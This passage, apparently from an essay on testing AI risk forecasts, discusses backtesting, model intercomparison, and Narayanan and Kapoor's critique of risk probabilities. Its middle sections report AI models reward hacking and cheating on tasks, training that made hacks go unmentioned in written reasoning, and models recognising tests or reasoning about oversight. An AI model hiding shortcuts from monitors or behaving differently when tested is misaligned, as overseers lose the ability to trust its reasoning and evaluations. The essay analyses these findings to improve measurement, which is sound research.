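To test a model on past data, the modeller picks an earlier date, gives the model only what people knew then, and compares its output with what happened next. Such a test could have caught the main error in Cotra's 2020 forecast decades before her median date of 2050. She assumed that effective computation would grow slowly, but by later estimates it was about nine times her forecast after two years.

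Timeline forecasters now test their models in a similar way, by comparing published forecasts with new results. The AI Futures Project did this and found that METR's assessment of Anthropic fell outside almost all of the project's simulations. Passing such a test is weak evidence for a model if the modeller chose its parameters to fit the same data.

AI takeover models can't be tested against past takeovers because there haven't been any. Misuse models can be compared with real incidents, but participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* expected this to be difficult too. Estimates of the damage from an attack vary widely between sources, and databases of software flaws typically don't record whether AI played a part. Attacks carried out without AI are also becoming harder to identify, so researchers are losing the baseline they need for comparison. They may have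 to recruit people and measure how much AI helps them.

### Giving several models the same inputs

In an intercomparison, several groups run their models on the same inputs. The National Academies committee wants this done for nuclear war. It took the idea from climate science, where early global models disagreed substantially. One catalogue now lists more than 30 such projects.

Nobody seems to have run a full intercomparison of AI risk models, though it would be fairly easy for models of AI progress. Forethought, Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project could all run their models with the same returns to research, stock of chips and initial speed-up, and report how far AI advances in two years. Unlike the AI Futures Project's model, Tadepalli's leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so comparing their results might show how much that choice matters.

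Groups building catastrophe models would first have to agree on what to compare. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports no consensus on which method, such as fault trees or Bayesian networks, suits each kind of risk. Cybersecurity modellers have MITRE ATT&CK, a shared list of the steps attackers take, but no equivalent exists for loss of control.

The workshop paper also argues that models can be useful together even if they disagree on the total. Suppose the yearly damage from some kind of attack is $1 billion in one model and $50 billion in another, but in both, safeguard A prevents more of it than safeguard B. A government choosing between A and B doesn't need to know which total is right. This is a good argument for having several models, provided they don't agree merely because they share a structure. Ten of the eleven models Froolow found used Carlsmith's chain, so agreement among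 those ten about which step matters would have been little better evidence than the result of one model.

### Which cruxes can researchers measure now?

The rate of efficiency progress is the most obvious candidate for testing. In the most direct estimate that Tadepalli uses, the computation an AI system needs for a given score on a test of graduate-level science falls about 3.2-fold per year. Alone, this estimate gives returns to research of 1.36, well above the threshold for an explosion. But it comes from the prices of a small set of open models over a short period, and pooling it with three estimates based on training lowers the figure to 1.07. AI companies could measure the rate on their own systems.

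Researchers can also measure how often AI systems misbehave in tests. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Such tests are relevant to catastrophe on the assumption, quoted in the title, that cheating on small tasks predicts worse behavior when the stakes are higher. That assumption is plausible but much harder to test than the cheating itself.

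Other researchers are studying where bad behaviour comes from. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards an AI system for good results. People have mostly debated these pressures without measuring them. Carlsmith worries that developers might select for systems that only appear to behave well. This is partly a claim about such pressures, so measuring them could eventually bear on his third premise.

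Independent researchers can repeat some of these experiments. Apollo Research and OpenAI designed a test for "reward seekers", systems that come to care about whatever determines their reward instead of the task they were given. They took copies of a model saved at different points in training and used invented documents to teach each copy that its grader favored one thing and some other authority, such as users or the law, favored another. They then checked which one each copy tried to satisfy. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, written during a training course, vigji (2026) tried this on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published copies from before and after the relevant training. The original result didn't replicate. This suggests that the result doesn't hold for every model, though one failed replication on a different model doesn't refute it.

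AI is much easier to study by experiment than nuclear winter. Researchers can train the same system twice, change one thing and compare the results, but nobody can repeat the Hiroshima fire with a different amount of fuel. The main weakness of these experiments is that outside researchers usually have to use smaller or older systems than the ones that worry people most.

The cruxes about warnings and correction are much harder to settle by measurement, because they concern what governments and companies would do. The nuclear chain has the same problem. The National Academies committee found that uncertainty is largest where human behaviour matters most, and that this is also where policymakers most need answers.

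### When the system reacts to the measurement

An AI system's behaviour can depend on whether it appears to be in a test, and training the system on what a test finds can spoil the test. Satellite observation, by contrast, doesn't affect how high soot rises.

Google described a clear example in October 2026. Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut they didn't intend. In one small training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also acted on the written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

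| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the signs of hacking, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Undisclosed hacks would have risen about fourfold, from 11 to 46, while disclosed hacks fell from 89 to 80. But anyone counting words about hacking would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

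In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although the run was small and Google didn't use it for any released model.

AI systems may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI uses the word "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that goes beyond the given scenario. The company found an increase in such reasoning across alignment tests, capability tests and games. Metagaming is not harmful in itself, but a system would need it to evade monitoring, and OpenAI warns that it may not stay visible in the written reasoning.

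To illustrate with invented numbers how this could affect a risk model, suppose a system cheats on 1% of tasks when it recognises a test and on 10% when it doesn't. If it recognises 80% of tests, researchers will measure a cheating rate of 2.8%. If a later version recognises 95%, they will measure about 1.5%, even though it cheats just as often in real use. The lower cheating rates of the newest models may well be genuine, but the rates alone can't rule out that the models have only become better at recognising tests.

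Researchers have some defences. Google could still detect the undisclosed shortcuts because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning, and had a comparison run as a control. Keeping at least one measurement out of training also helps. But the right test may not exist yet. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which nobody knew at its release because the benchmark for this didn't exist.

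### Where else the comparison fails

Anyone with a new estimate of soot can use a climate model, and then Xia's results, to work out roughly how many people might go hungry, but no agreed model converts a 3% cheating rate into a chance of disempowerment. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes benchmark scores as useful signs that a capability exists, not as measures of how likely people are to use it or how much harm would follow. Nuclear winter modellers broadly agree on how the climate would respond, but they can't measure the burning cities that would produce the soot. AI researchers have nearly the opposite problem, because they can measure the systems but don't agree on what would happen next.

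AI measurements also go out of date much faster. The fuel in Karachi won't change much while a research team surveys it. If time horizons double every 131 days, a study that takes a year to publish describes systems with about a seventh of the current time horizon. Most AI risk models also assume a fixed attack and a fixed defence, although both sides adapt. The workshop participants doubted that modellers had the resources to keep up.

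Forecasts can also change the outcome. A widely believed 20% risk of catastrophe might lead to safeguards that reduce the risk to 5%, and the forecast would look alarmist even if it had been right. Nuclear forecasts can have this effect too, and Sagan wanted his to lead to smaller arsenals. A nuclear forecast may change the chance of war or the choice of targets, but it can't change how much soot a given fire makes. An AI forecast can affect almost every step, including how much companies spend on alignment and whether they deploy a system.

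A single probability for "AI risk" is hard to interpret unless the forecaster specifies which policies it assumes. A reader of an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI with asteroids. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an impact if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid, which helps governments judge what deflection is worth. The reader argued that AI has no such baseline, because AI doesn't exist without human activity, and companies work on making their systems controllable anyway in order to sell them. Forecasters can still compare two specified policies, such as requiring outside tests before deployment and not requiring them, so the reader's conclusion that probabilities are useless here goes too far.

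### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to governments relying on forecasts of AI risk, though not to forecasting as an academic exercise. A government that restricts people's freedom, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly, owes those people a justification, and Narayanan and Kapoor think none of the ways to justify a probability works for AI extinction.

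An inductive estimate comes from similar past events. Insurers can predict a driver's accidents from other drivers' records, and choosing a different set of records might change the answer by 20%. For AI extinction, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

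A deductive estimate comes from a trusted theory. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of one that works is the estimate of asteroid risk, which combines theory with observation. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. To estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe, researchers use data from nuclear tests and some assumptions about how much dust would darken the sky and ruin harvests. So even this estimate includes a step much like those in nuclear winter models. For AI, the unknowns concern technology and governance, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no theory that could do what physics does for asteroid estimates.

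Only subjective judgement remains, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it too close to zero to be visible on the graph. The forecasters' written reasons contained much speculation but no quantitative models of how powerful AI might lead to disaster.

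Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't reveal who exaggerates small risks, which limits how far a good record can make up for missing reasons. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts with a logarithmic scoring rule, or a trillion with the more common Brier score, to be 95% sure that the first forecaster gets the better score.

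Those numbers overstate the difficulty, because they assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answer the same ones, their scores differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, and about 100,000 questions would be enough with the logarithmic rule. Asking only about such rare events reduces this to roughly 1,000. Even fewer would be needed to detect a forecaster who gives 1% to events with a true chance of one in a million. If 300 such events all failed to happen, that would be strong evidence against the 1%. The main difficulty is finding 300 events similar enough to an AI takeover, which is the same problem that inductive estimates face.

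Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophe may be more likely to take up forecasting. The two writers set aside reasons the estimates might be too low, arguing that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict others. This principle is defensible for lawmaking, but it doesn't show that the estimates are biased upwards overall.

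The essay's critique of bare percentages is strong. A minister could reasonably ignore a survey that reported only an average "chance of doom". But the essay also predicts that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. Another reader objected that the uncertainty applies to this prediction too. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it.

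Governments also can't avoid acting on some view of the risk, even if they never write down a number. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year. The safeguard is worth its cost if:

chance of disaster × 50% × $100 trillion > $50 billion

The safeguard is worth its cost if the chance is above 0.1%. A government that accepts these figures but rejects the safeguard because of its cost is acting as if the chance were lower. To decide, it only needs a reason to think the chance is above or below 0.1%, not a precise estimate.

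The calculation doesn't supply that reason, and it is easy to abuse. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. Counting everyone who might ever live as part of the loss can make almost any safeguard look worthwhile at almost any probability. Limiting the loss to people alive today makes this harder, but a 1% risk to billions of lives would still justify drastic measures, so it matters a great deal how well supported the 1% estimate is.

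A range stated with the assumptions that determine it is more useful for choosing research. Tadepalli's simulations, for example, give a clear reason to measure efficiency progress, even though they don't give a probability of an intelligence explosion. A range can also help in choosing safeguards if forecasters say what kind of range it is. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that models covering only some of the ways AI could cause harm may give a lower bound on the total. A lower bound can be enough for deciding which protection to improve first, but declaring a system safe requires an upper bound.

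Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They want forecasters to publish their evidence and reasoning, praise the 2022 tournament for doing so, and support forecasts of nearer milestones. They also favour policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. Outside testing and better incident reports could plausibly meet that standard. A long pause in AI development couldn't, because it would sacrifice a great deal if the risk is 0.01% and might be well justified if it is 10%. A government considering a pause would still have to judge which figure is closer to the truth.
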